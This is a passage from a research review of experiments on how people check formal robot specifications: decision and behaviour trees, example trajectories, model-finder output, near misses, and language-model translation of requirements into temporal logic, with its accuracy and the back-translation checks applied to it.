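Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested what happens when people have to read a decision tree while doing another task. Their robot helped a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. It used two decision trees, each two questions deep, one to guess what the player was doing and one to choose its own action.

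In a preliminary experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions: with no explanation, with a short phrase about what the robot was doing, and with the trees, in which the active branch was highlighted. The game stopped every two minutes for questions. The phrase and the trees both helped people understand the robot's current decisions, but only the trees significantly improved on no explanation when people had to look ahead.

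Some of those forward-looking questions asked for the robot's next action, some asked what it would do if the inputs were different, and others asked what inputs would lead to an action the player wanted. To answer the last kind, a reader has to start from the end of a path and work back to its conditions, as a reviewer looking for a counterexample also has to do. Paleja and colleagues combined the three kinds into one score, though, so it isn't clear how well people worked backwards. The trees also had only four endings each.

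The advantage disappeared when 30 other people built the house with the robot against the clock. The 13 slower players finished faster with the short phrase than with either the trees or no explanation. The 17 faster players took longer with an explanation than without one, and longer with both trees on the screen than with one. Participants still rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its trees than when it gave no explanation.

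Paleja and colleagues divided the players into fast and slow after looking at their solo building times, and both groups are small, so the exact pattern may not replicate. Reviewers can also study a specification in their own time, so the drawback of reading during a game may not apply to them.

### Behaviour trees

Roboticists also use behaviour trees, which look like decision trees but work differently. A behaviour tree is a program for running a robot. A signal called a tick travels down from the root many times a second, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node succeeds only if all its children succeed, while a selector node needs just one to succeed.

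*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves objects between two stations. A selector at the top of the tree checks at every tick whether the battery is below 30%. The robot may therefore break off on its way to put something down, recharge and resume where it stopped. To predict this, a reader has to picture the same tree at different moments, whereas a reader of a decision tree follows one path once.

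Ghzouli and colleagues introduced behaviour trees to a team at a car company over three months and then surveyed 34 robotics practitioners. 79% of them agreed that the trees make a robot's decision logic easier to read, and 3% disagreed. When asked about their own projects, 72% reported that people understood the robot better, and 10% reported that people understood it worse. One practitioner found large trees intimidating and warned that readers deep in one branch must still watch conditions "all the way on the other side of the tree".

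These opinions come from people who had mostly chosen to work with behaviour trees, and nobody tested their understanding. In the experiments with cars and Minecraft, people's preferences often did not match their performance, so the 79% is weak evidence of whether practitioners would spot a faulty tree.

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people build trees rather than check them. Sixty people, mostly engineering students and software developers, had 15 minutes for each of three simulated tasks, such as setting a table. They averaged 30 when they built the tree by hand and 91 with the full AI assistant, on a scale where 0 is a tree that fails at once and 100 is the best result anyone achieved. People with the assistant also did better than the assistant alone.

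This is weak evidence that users understood the assistant's trees, because the editor displayed a score for each suggestion and could simulate it, so a user could accept a good tree without following its logic. The low scores for hand-built trees are more informative, because users scored poorly even though a good solution had only about 15 nodes. The tasks contained no random events, because early trials had suggested that trees able to handle them would be too hard to build in the time available. A reviewer of a real robot has to consider such events.

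### From thresholds to temporal conditions

The main evidence for trees is Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, and there are good reasons to doubt that its results extend to trees of temporal formulas. Each question in the car's tree is about the situation at that moment, so a reader can answer it from a clip. To answer a temporal question, the reader has to keep track of an interval and perhaps a second operator nested inside the first. Readers make more mistakes on such questions, and the mistakes add up along a path. If someone answers each temporal question correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, they get all three questions on a path right only 73% of the time.

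The two kinds of tree also differ in how their paths end. A path in the car's tree ends in an action, so a reader who follows it learns what the car will do. A path in a specification's tree ends in "allowed", which covers every trajectory, good or bad, that gives the same answers. In the corridor tree, for example, the parked robot and the robot that comes home reach the same ending.

A reader needs a trajectory to answer even the first question in a temporal tree. The experiments gave people a case, either a video clip or a game in progress, and the tree helped them work out what followed from it. In validation, reviewers have to come up with the case themselves, which may be why temporal trees gave no detectable advantage in Siu's experiment.

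Trees could still be useful once someone has a suspicious trajectory. Software can evaluate every temporal condition on it and highlight the resulting path through the tree, as the Minecraft display did for the robot's current decision. The reviewer would then see which conditions led to the trajectory being accepted, without evaluating any intervals. None of these experiments tested this with temporal conditions.

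## Experiments that put example behaviours beside the specification

Decision trees helped people who had a particular case in front of them, but reviewers have to think of cases themselves. Researchers have tried to solve this either by having reviewers work through trajectories of their own before answering or by having software pick trajectories for them.

### Reviewers who draw trajectories

Hurley and colleagues tried the first approach with 55 adults, most of them volunteers from the same MIT pool that Siu had used. Their game was simpler than the earlier one, but the STL formulas were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. The blue robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player, and doesn't have to return home. For each of ten pairs of map and specification, participants judged whether every plan that met the specification would win. They earned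 $15, plus $2 for each correct answer.

A control group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw trajectories on the map:

- To answer "valid", they had to draw three trajectories that met the specification and won.
- To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that met the specification and lost.

In one of the drawing groups, a runtime monitor rejected any trajectory that broke the specification. After three rejections in a row, participants could give up and guess, and the guess counted as wrong. The other drawing group had no monitor.

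| Group | People | Gave up on the task | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, unchecked | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, checked | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

(The table leaves out four people who thought aloud during the task. The accuracy and time columns also leave out the eight who gave up, for example by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. Hurley and colleagues worked out who these were after the experiment.)

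Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.453). The paper reports an F statistic of 0.0804, which would give a p of about 0.92. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since an F of 0.804 would give the printed p, but the differences are far from significant with either value.

The two drawing groups together scored about 4.5 points higher than the control group, but the groups were small, and the margin of error runs from 5 points worse to 14 points better. Drawing could therefore help moderately, but it is very unlikely to help enough to make reviewers reliable. Hurley and colleagues say that accuracy between 60% and 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses.

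No group was significantly more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were more confident overall, including on questions they got wrong.

#### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

Participants in Hurley's experiment averaged 65% overall, compared with 45% in Siu's. But Hurley's control group scored 62% without drawing, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments. Siu's participants chose from three answers and Hurley's from two, which raises the expected score for guessing from 33% to 50%. A standard correction for guessing reduces the averages to about 18% for Siu and 30% for Hurley. Siu's participants also lost the point if they rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason, which couldn't happen with two answers. The experiments also used different game rules, specifications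 and participants.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications this time, so the affirmation bias did not reappear. With two answers, "valid" is no longer the obvious guess. The drawing groups also had a reason to avoid answering "valid", because approving a specification took three drawings and rejecting it took only one.

### Good examples with wrong answers

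In the unchecked group, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification. Some were one step late, others left whole parts of the formula unsatisfied, and a few were too short to be meaningful. In the checked group, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 trajectories (21%).

In the unchecked group, people who drew trajectories that met the specification were more likely to answer correctly when the specification was valid, but more likely to answer wrongly when it was invalid (p < 0.001 for both).

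This happened because the two answers required different examples. On an invalid specification, a participant who wrongly answers "valid" has to draw three runs that obey the specification and win. These are fairly easy to draw, because the robot only has to do its job within the rules. The right answer, "invalid", requires a run that obeys the specification and loses, which is much harder to find. But a participant who only suspected a flaw could draw the robot running into a red player, without checking whether the specification allowed it, and still score the point.

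If a specification is valid, no trajectory can obey it and lose, so anyone who wrongly answered "invalid" and drew a losing trajectory must have drawn one that violated the specification. The link between good drawings and right answers on these cases is therefore weak evidence that drawing helped people understand.

In the corridor, three drawings of robots that go to the flag and come home would also all be correct, even though the original formula is wrong. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing may have led people to focus on only some of the allowed trajectories, when the question was about all of them.

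If the interface had accepted an "invalid" answer only with a run that obeyed the specification and lost, nobody could have rejected a valid specification except by giving up. The paper describes an automatic check that the run obeyed the specification, but not one that it lost. If the interface had enforced both, the checked group would have made hardly any mistakes on valid specifications, and the results would probably have shown validity as a factor in accuracy. Enforcing both would still not prevent the more dangerous error of accepting a bad specification, since a reviewer can always find three good runs for one.

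Six participants commented that the robot had to both avoid being caught and reach the goal. One of them described looking for ways to lose, and imagined that the robot "was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". This is the right way to look for a counterexample, but the paper doesn't report how well this participant scored. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for counterexamples, and testing people who already do so in their jobs, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

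Automatic checking did seem to make the work less unpleasant. Of the fourteen participants who complained of confusion or frustration, eight were in the unchecked group, five in the control group and one in the checked group.

#### Predicting the verdict first

Drawing a trajectory can also expose a misread operator if people have to predict whether it satisfies the formula before they see the answer. Salamah, Del Buono and colleagues describe a tool that works this way for LTL in *Enhancing Property Specification Tools With Validation Techniques*. In their example, a student formalises "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment" as G(r ⇒ F a). He expects the formula to reject a trace in which the request and the only acknowledgment happen in the same state, but the tool accepts it. He learns that "eventually" includes the present, asks his team what the requirement meant, and changes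 the formula to G(r ⇒ X F a).

The paper presents this as a scenario and doesn't test the tool on users. The method can correct a misreading only if the user happens to try a trace on which the wrong and right readings give different results. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) says that writing a varied set of tests by hand is laborious and error-prone, and examines whether the language model GPT-5 can write them instead.

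### What people learn from a model finder

A model finder is a program that searches for an example that satisfies a set of constraints. Alloy, the best known in software engineering, can also search for counterexamples to a property its user has written. There are usually many examples, so researchers have proposed principles for choosing which to show first. One is to prefer minimal examples, which contain nothing that could be left out.

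Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested this on about 60 computer science students at Brown University (*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, 2017). The students had specified a program that frees a memory cell once no other cell refers to it. This method never frees cells that refer to each other in a loop, because each one is still referred to by another. Alloy showed the students counterexamples of this kind, and they had to add a constraint that ruled out loops of every size.

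| | Minimal counterexamples | Maximal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to ordinary Alloy | 28 | 10 |
| Ruled out all loops | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

The minimal counterexamples showed a cell that refers to itself, because that is the smallest possible loop, and three of the seven students who stayed in that group ruled out only self-references. The maximal examples also contained longer loops, but the self-references stood out in the diagram. So many students dropped out that the two groups can't be compared fairly. The dropout rate is still a warning, because four out of five students abandoned the display that looked best in theory. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, an earlier set of crowd-sourced studies, found that minimal counterexamples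 helped in some cases and did harm in others.

A reviewer of a robot's specification could make the same mistake as these students. After seeing the parked robot, the reviewer might forbid parking at the flag, but the formula would still allow the robot to wander between cells 2 and 3 until time runs out.

Danas and colleagues also tested whether it helps to highlight the relevant part of a specification. Crowd workers read a list of rules in English, saw a configuration that the rules forbid, and had to say which rule was responsible. For one group, the software highlighted only rules that made that configuration impossible. For the other, it highlighted a larger set of rules that together exclude every configuration of that kind. In an address book task, 54% of workers answered correctly with the narrower highlighting, compared with 18% with the broader highlighting. In a grade book task,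 the figures were 73% and 43%. The narrower highlighting in the address book task marked only the correct rule, yet 46% of the workers who saw it chose another.

#### Near misses

Examples of what a specification forbids may teach people more than further examples of what it allows. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, recruited 848 people online and had them work out hidden rules from diagrams. After screening, each group had about 30 people. In the standard group, all twelve diagrams obeyed the rules. In another group, every third diagram was a near miss, which broke exactly one rule and was labelled invalid. Everyone then judged whether eight new diagrams obeyed the rules.

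| Hidden rules about | Correct, allowed examples only | Correct, with near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary creatures that sing to each other at meals | 69% | 77% |
| Imaginary creatures that cook for their families | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's flight plan | 72% | 76% |

Only the difference for the family dinner was significant (p = 0.001). The first two sets of rules are logically identical, but one uses "parent of" where the other uses "singing to". People already know that nobody is their own ancestor, which probably helped them with the family version. As in Vinter's experiments with Z, the content of a rule changed how well people reasoned about it.

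Other changes to the display mattered less. Showing three or six allowed examples at once made no difference. A button that turned a near miss into a similar allowed example lowered scores on the singing creatures but seemed to help on the spaceship, the most complicated of the three. Near misses had no detectable effect when participants had to pick the four true rules from a list of eight statements, a task closer to understanding a whole specification. On a harder set of rules about a town, 29 people who saw near misses scored 45% and then 55%, about as well as guessing.

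Dyer and colleagues deliberately never showed anyone the specification. A reviewer has the specification and also knows the intent, so the benefit might be larger or smaller in a review. Unlike allowed examples, near misses can show a reviewer that a specification forbids too much. For example, the first repair of the corridor formula forbids the robot that dawdles on the way home. That robot breaks only the clause about the flag and the return, so it is a near miss, and an owner who saw it labelled "forbidden" could object.

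The search for near misses can also reveal a clause that has no effect. For each clause, the software looks for a trajectory that breaks that clause and satisfies the rest. In the original corridor formula, the search succeeds for the flag clause (a robot that never leaves home) and for the cell limit (a robot that goes on to cell 5 after the flag). It fails for the home clause, F[0,10](x = 0), because every robot starts in cell 0. A message reporting this failure would strongly suggest that something is wrong with the clause, but it wouldn't prove it, because the search also fails for the cell limit in the first repair, where the redundancy is harmless. Dyer's team avoided this situation by designing rules that did not depend on each other.

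### Asking an agent for examples

A model finder chooses the examples itself, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a query interface for a driving agent, lets the user choose them. People without training in logic had done well at reading and writing queries in this interface. In a second study, 13 graduate students used either the interface or a fixed list of clips to find a fault in an agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash.

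Eight students could search a library of recorded drives, for instance for clips that start in a certain lane. The other five got 40 clips that a program had picked for importance and variety. Everyone first watched two clips of the fault and guessed what triggered it, then used the search tool or the 40 clips to test the guess. An answer scored 3 if it named the exact trigger and 0 if it named something unrelated.

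| | Queries (8 students) | Fixed clips (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of first guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score of final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in final answer | 4 | 1 |

These results favour queries, but the groups are tiny, and the students with fixed clips started ahead, which gave them less room to improve. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, because a student who listed the right trigger among several guesses got 2 points at first, but the final answer had to be a single guess, which could only score 0, 1 or 3.

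The students' comments about their search are more informative. To rule out an explanation, they needed to see cases where the supposed trigger was absent or only partly present. One student who suspected that the trigger was "lane 2 and above a car" searched for drives above a car in other lanes. The students with fixed clips couldn't search this way, and one said that even 100 more videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute".

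Reviewers of a specification could use queries in the same way. Someone who asks for an allowed trajectory that ends away from home will get the parked robot or one like it. But they will only think to ask if they already suspect that the specification doesn't require the robot to return, and forming that suspicion is the hardest part of the review. The source of the examples also matters, because finding no match in a library of recorded drives only shows that nobody recorded one, while a solver that covers every allowed trajectory can show that none exists.

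### Timelines

Another approach is to draw all the allowed trajectories in one diagram. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?*, argue that sets of good and bad examples are not enough to understand a formula, and present a program called ltl2timeline that draws a diagram from an LTL formula. The program translates the formula into an automaton, generates an expression that describes every path through the automaton, then simplifies the expression and draws it. Each node in the diagram is a time step with a condition that must hold there. Marks show which steps can repeat, and parallel lines show alternatives. For "*a* is eventually true", the timeline has zero or more steps where *a* is false, one step where *a* is true, and then a box showing that anything may happen from then on.

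A timeline could make the corridor flaw easier to see than English text or a tree does. Without its deadlines, the original formula requires F flag and F home, in either order. The automaton has to track which has already happened, so the diagram should have one line where the flag comes first and another where home comes first. On the second line, after "home" and then "flag", the robot may do anything except enter cell 5. A reader who asks what happens at the end of that line would see that the robot can stay parked.

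The program's drawings can get large. If a robot has to visit several places in any order, the number of possible orders grows from 6 for three places to 120 for five. Because the program works on LTL, it also cannot draw STL's time intervals.

The paper proves that the diagrams are correct, but its contributions do not include a study with readers. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) suggest that non-experts could use these timelines, along with explanations by a language model, to check generated formulas, but they measure only the quality of the formulas. In *Visualization of Temporal Logic Specifications*, Scott-Brown and Papachristodoulou (2017) link symbols, text and a diagram of the same specification, and add an example trajectory that satisfies it. Given Hurley's results, adding a single satisfying example looks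 risky, because it may reassure a reviewer who should be looking for a failure.

### Examples with the smallest margin

If software is to show reviewers a few trajectories out of thousands, it needs a rule for choosing them. Hurley and colleagues propose a varied set of trajectories that only just satisfy the specification, as these may be the edge cases a reviewer should see. STL has a measure for this, called robustness, which is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. It works as follows:

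- For a condition such as x ≤ 4, the margin at one step is 4 − x.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin in the interval.
- For "eventually", it is the largest margin in the interval.
- For several conditions joined by "and", it is the smallest of their margins.

A negative margin means that the trajectory breaks the formula. For G[0,10](x ≤ 4), the margin is the minimum of 4 − x over the run. An exact condition such as x = 3 leaves no room at all, so suppose the engineer allows half a cell either way. Its margin is then 0.5 − |x − 3|, or 0.5 when the robot is in cell 3. Three trajectories that satisfy the original corridor formula have these margins:

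| Trajectory | Flag clause | Home clause | Cell limit | Whole formula | Meets the intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The third robot has the smallest margin. It touches cell 4 and then goes home as it should. The parked robot has the same margins as the first robot, which does everything right. Robustness measures how close a trajectory comes to breaking the formula, and the parked robot isn't close to breaking it.

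In this corridor, the method would probably find the flaw anyway, but by luck. Of the 5,080 trajectories that the original formula allows, 2,379 touch cell 4, and only 64 of those meet the intent. A robot that goes past the flag has less time to get home, so these trajectories fail even more often than the rest.

Randomly chosen examples are unlikely to reveal a missing requirement if its absence rarely affects behaviour. The version with wider intervals and no clause about cell 5 allows 760 trajectories, including one that enters cell 5. All 760 have a margin of 0.5 because a missing clause doesn't affect the margin, so the margin doesn't single out the trajectory that enters cell 5. Examples with small margins are good at exposing a wrong number. If the owner had also wanted the robot to stay out of cell 4, the third robot in the table would have shown the mistake immediately.

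### Examples that separate two specifications

A solver can also look for a trajectory that satisfies one specification and violates another. Given the original corridor formula and the first repair, it can search for one of the 4,581 trajectories that the original allows and the repair forbids. In 4,370 of these, the robot fails to come home after the flag, so the solver is very likely to return a run like the parked robot's. The other 211 meet the intent, and the repair forbids them only because the robot takes too long to get home.

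The original formula is wrong if the owner rejects the parked robot, and the repair is wrong if the owner accepts a dawdling robot. In both cases, the owner only has to judge whether one run is acceptable, without reading a formula.

The method works even when bad trajectories are rare. When the solver compares the specification with and without the clause about cell 5, it returns the one trajectory on which the two versions differ. A random sample would probably miss that trajectory.

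However, the solver needs the second specification, and an engineer who could write the repair would usually have noticed the flaw already. Software therefore has to produce the alternatives, for example by dropping a clause, changing a number, or nesting one "eventually" inside another. Nesting would turn the original corridor formula into something like the repair, even if nobody had thought about the order of the visits.

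### Letting reviewers choose between specifications

Siu and colleagues suggested that reviewers should choose between several specifications instead of judging one. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that does this through examples. A language model turns a person's description into several candidate formulas. The tool takes two candidates at a time and finds traces that satisfy one but not the other, and the person accepts or rejects each trace. The tool drops candidates that conflict with the answers, and either returns the last one left or reports that none fits.

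In experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the candidate expressions. That result counts against the simplest version of Siu's suggestion, in which reviewers would compare several formulas and pick one. Offering a choice can help if software turns it into judgements about single trajectories, but it doesn't help much if people have to read every formula.

Prasad and colleagues gave details of the LTL study in their 2026 talk. The participants knew essentially no LTL, and the candidates were answers that people had given in earlier surveys of misconceptions, so the wrong ones were realistic. Participants classified a median of 13 traces for nine candidates, 10 for seven and 8 for three. Fewer are logically needed, because each clear verdict on a trace that distinguishes two candidates eliminates at least one of them, so two verdicts are enough for three candidates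 and eight are enough for nine. Extra questions can protect against a careless answer, but Prasad and colleagues warn that a long series of questions, however simple, tires people and leads to mistakes.

The approach's main weakness is that it only tests differences between candidates. Suppose the corridor owner has two candidates, the original formula and a version that gives the robot until step 7 to reach the flag. Both have the idle home clause. They disagree only about the 1,078 trajectories in which the robot first reaches the flag at step 7, and in 1,029 of those it doesn't get home in time. The owner will most likely see one of these and reject it for that reason. Since the candidates differ only in their deadlines, the tool has to treat this as an objection to the later deadline. It returns the original formula, which still has the flaw the owner noticed.

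A tool could guard against this by asking the owner to judge a few randomly chosen trajectories that the winning formula allows. With the original corridor formula, about 86% of those are failures, so the chance that three would all look fine is about 0.3%. This check would miss rare failures, such as the single run through cell 5. To catch that one, the tool would need a candidate formula that includes the missing clause.

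## Studies of specifications written or restated by language models

Unlike PICK, most tools that use a language model to write formulas require the person to read the formula or a restatement of it. The person types a request in English, a model translates it into a formula, and the person must confirm the formula before a planner or verifier uses it. Few people can read temporal logic, so they are often shown an English restatement, usually also written by a model. The sentence they approve is then two translations away from their request, and either translation can be wrong.

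### How often models write the right formula

Published accuracy figures vary a lot, and the studies use different test data. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, built STL-DivEn, a data set of 16,000 English requirements with their STL formulas. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, used an older data set, DeepSTL, whose sentences were generated from a grammar, and made a harder one, STL-Bench, in which 73% of the requirements need a calculation first, such as converting feet to metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, tested GPT-5.2 on a public benchmark for STL and LTL. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, compiled 1,000 robot delivery tasks.

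| Tested by | Logic and data | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | STL, STL-DivEn | 56% for their own system, 47% for GPT-4 |
| Ye and colleagues | STL, DeepSTL | 81% for a small model trained on the task, 66% for Claude Opus 4.7, 52% for GPT-5.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | STL, STL-Bench in English | 51% for their trained model, 31% for DeepSeek-V4, 26% for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | STL, public benchmark | 52% for GPT-5.2 |
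| Wang and colleagues | LTL, public benchmark | 35% to 50% for GPT-5.2, depending on the difficulty level |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | LTL, 15 requirements | 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2 |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | LTL, 182 of the robot tasks | 87% for GPT-4o |

(All of these models have successors by now, so the best current accuracy is probably higher.)

GPT-5.2 scored 83% on Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements but at most 50% on Wang and colleagues' LTL benchmark. Differences in grading probably explain some of that gap. Newcomb and Ochoa read every formula and accepted any that captured the requirement, whereas Wang and colleagues compared each formula with a single reference answer. Their benchmark also pairs 114 sentences with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could score 100%.

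Ye and colleagues had people judge 100 English cases from STL-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26% under strict automatic matching and 53% under human grading, while the trained model rose only from 51% to 53%. Automatic matching had apparently raised the trained model's score because that model wrote formulas in the benchmark's own style. The study treated the human verdicts as correct, so it did not measure how often the graders were wrong. If they had an affirmation bias like the one Siu and colleagues found, 53% is too high.

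Experts can be consistent when checking translations into formal specifications. For *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), two experts independently labelled 599 translations as right or wrong and agreed on 99.5% of them, even though the sample deliberately included many cases on which automatic judges had disagreed. Two experts can still share a misreading, and these two had the easier task of comparing a formula with a written sentence rather than with an unwritten intent.

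Some of the translation errors involve ordinary words. In one example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated "unless" as a plain "not", although the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". In another, GPT-4o's formula did not allow for the time a system may take to respond, which the correct formula expresses with an "eventually".

### Correcting a translation piece by piece

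*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool for reviewing such translations. The model lists phrases from the request beside the piece of formula it chose for each. Users can edit, add or delete these pairs, and the model then translates the request again, guided by the corrected pairs. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model first wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b to hold all the time. After the researchers changed the piece for "b holds as well" to "⇒ b", the tool produced the correct formula, G(a ⇒ b).

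Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a model to translate. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, translated 16 of them (44%) into the correct formula. Cosler and colleagues, who knew which formula each expert had intended, then edited the pairs for the other 20 themselves and got 15 of them right within three rounds, which raised the total to 31 (86%). Correcting the pairs therefore usually led to a correct formula, but the study had no independent reviewers, so it didn't test whether a user would notice which pair needs correcting.

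Correct pieces can also add up to a questionable whole. In the paper's opening example, two grants g0 and g1 must not hold at the same time until something allows it (a). The tool returns this formula, which Cosler and colleagues describe as correct:

G( ¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a )

The G applies the "until" at every step, so the formula requires permission to be given infinitely often and lets the grants coincide only at steps where permission holds. A system that gets permission once at the start and never again violates the formula. A user who checks the pair that the tool displays, "do not hold at the same time" and ¬(g0 ∧ g1), will find nothing wrong with it.

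### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation treats the formula as a whole. The method that Wang and colleagues use works like this:

1. One model writes a formula for the request.
2. GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English without seeing the request.
3. GPT-5.4 compares this paraphrase with the request and scores the match on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning.
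4. The first model translates the request five more times, and the program measures how often the results agree.
5. The program combines the two scores and accepts the formula if the result passes a threshold, which the researchers set using translations they already knew to be right or wrong.

The scores separate right from wrong translations only moderately well. With back-translation alone, a wrong STL translation got a more suspicious score than a right one 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 69% for LTL and 87% for SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations, where a specially trained model produced the translations. Adding the repeated translations raised these figures to 71%, 71% and 92%. On STL, a judge that compared the formula directly with the request did as well as back-translation.

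The method's statistical guarantee covers all requests, including those where the program refuses the translation. With a risk budget of 10%, the program accepts a wrong formula for at most 10% of all requests on average. It accepted only 35% of the STL translations at that setting, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas (10 out of 35) could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues report only machine scores, and no people reviewed the paraphrases. One of their examples suggests that people would find some of them confusing. The request was for two objects to overlap for ten time units without a break, starting at some time between 12 and 17. The model wrote:

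F[12,17] G[20,30] overlap

The paraphrase says the overlap holds "at all times between 20 and 30". Most readers would take these as clock times, but the interval is nested inside the F operator, so the overlap has to start between 32 and 37. The judge flagged this translation. A human reader would probably also see that 20 and 30 don't belong there, but could still misunderstand what the formula requires.

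### When the restatement repeats the request

A restatement can also hide an error completely. Suppose the corridor's owner asks for a visit to the flag followed by a return home, and a model writes the original faulty formula. If the model still has the request in view, it may describe the formula like this:

*The robot visits the flag within six steps, then returns home by step 10, and never enters cell 5.*

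This restatement describes what the owner wanted, so the owner should approve it. But the formula doesn't require the robot to return home after visiting the flag, and the owner can't discover that by reading the restatement, however carefully. A faithful restatement would say that the robot is at home at some point in the first ten steps, possibly before it visits the flag.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this limits a review. Suppose a model has written 10 faulty formulas and restates 8 of them faithfully. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faults in faithful restatements finds about 5. The other 2 restatements express the original request, so they don't show the faults in the formulas. The reviewer therefore approves about 5 faulty formulas, including 2 that even a perfect reader would have missed. If the model also wrote 10 correct formulas and the reviewer approved them all, about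 a third of the approved formulas would be wrong.

One precaution is to hide the requirement from the model that restates the formal text in English. Amster and colleagues tested this with 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, using program contracts and mathematical theorems, not temporal logic. One model restated the formal text without seeing the requirement, and another judged whether the restatement and the requirement meant the same. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs, the judge was right 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal text was right 80% to 84% of the time, or 83% to 89% with the judge's list of hints.

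Letting the first model see the requirement lowered the scores by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The drop is small, but it only measures how often the judging model was misled. Nobody counted how many restatements hid an error, and no human reviewers took part.

Most of the method's advantage came from rejecting fewer good specifications. On theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, the method caught 88% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 96% for the single model with hints, so it does worse where approving a bad specification is the more serious mistake. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

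Mathematicians already use blind back-translation. *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) includes two independent back-translations by AI agents that had no access to the manuscript, on the grounds that two translation errors are unlikely to cancel out. This argument is weaker when the same model translates in both directions. A model that treats the operator U as weak "until" would turn "keep the gripper closed until you reach the shelf, or forever" into "closed U shelf", then translate that back into the original sentence. The restatement would match the request even though the formula is wrong, because U requires the robot to reach the shelf eventually. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a good round trip doesn't always mean the first translation was right.

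A program with fixed translation rules avoids both problems, since it doesn't take the request as input and always gives each operator the same meaning. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes such programs because language models can introduce errors when they restate formal text. It is hard to write rules that produce fluent text. Siu's indented English was also a faithful restatement, but it didn't detectably help reviewers.

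### Explanations that match phrases to symbols

Newcomb and Ochoa had each model write one or two paragraphs explaining which part of the formula expresses which part of the requirement. The researchers found these explanations useful when grading the study's 450 formulas, but didn't test them on non-experts, the intended readers.

One of their requirements shows why such a test is needed. It allows manual override except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini gave this formula, where a means that an automatic mode is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that override is permitted:

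G( (a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) ⇒ X p )

This formula requires that override be permitted when neither condition holds. It doesn't restrict override when one of them does, so a system that always permits override satisfies it. A complete version would also need something like G((e ∨ h) ⇒ ¬p). The models made this kind of mistake repeatedly, and only 5 of their 30 formulas for this requirement were correct.

A phrase-by-phrase explanation could easily miss the problem, because every phrase has a counterpart in the formula. "Except during EMCON and HERO" corresponds to ¬e ∧ ¬h, and "override is allowed" corresponds to p. To find the problem, the reader has to ask what the formula requires when the "if" part is false, which people find hard. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend checking every implication by hand.

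### Asking the user only when the models are unsure

Sundarsingh and colleagues' program involves the user while it builds the formula, one operator or proposition at a time. For each position, it asks GPT-4o ten times what should come next and keeps every answer that comes up often enough. If more than one answer is left, it asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps only the answers that both models gave. If more than one still remains, the user chooses between them, or stops the translation if none is right.

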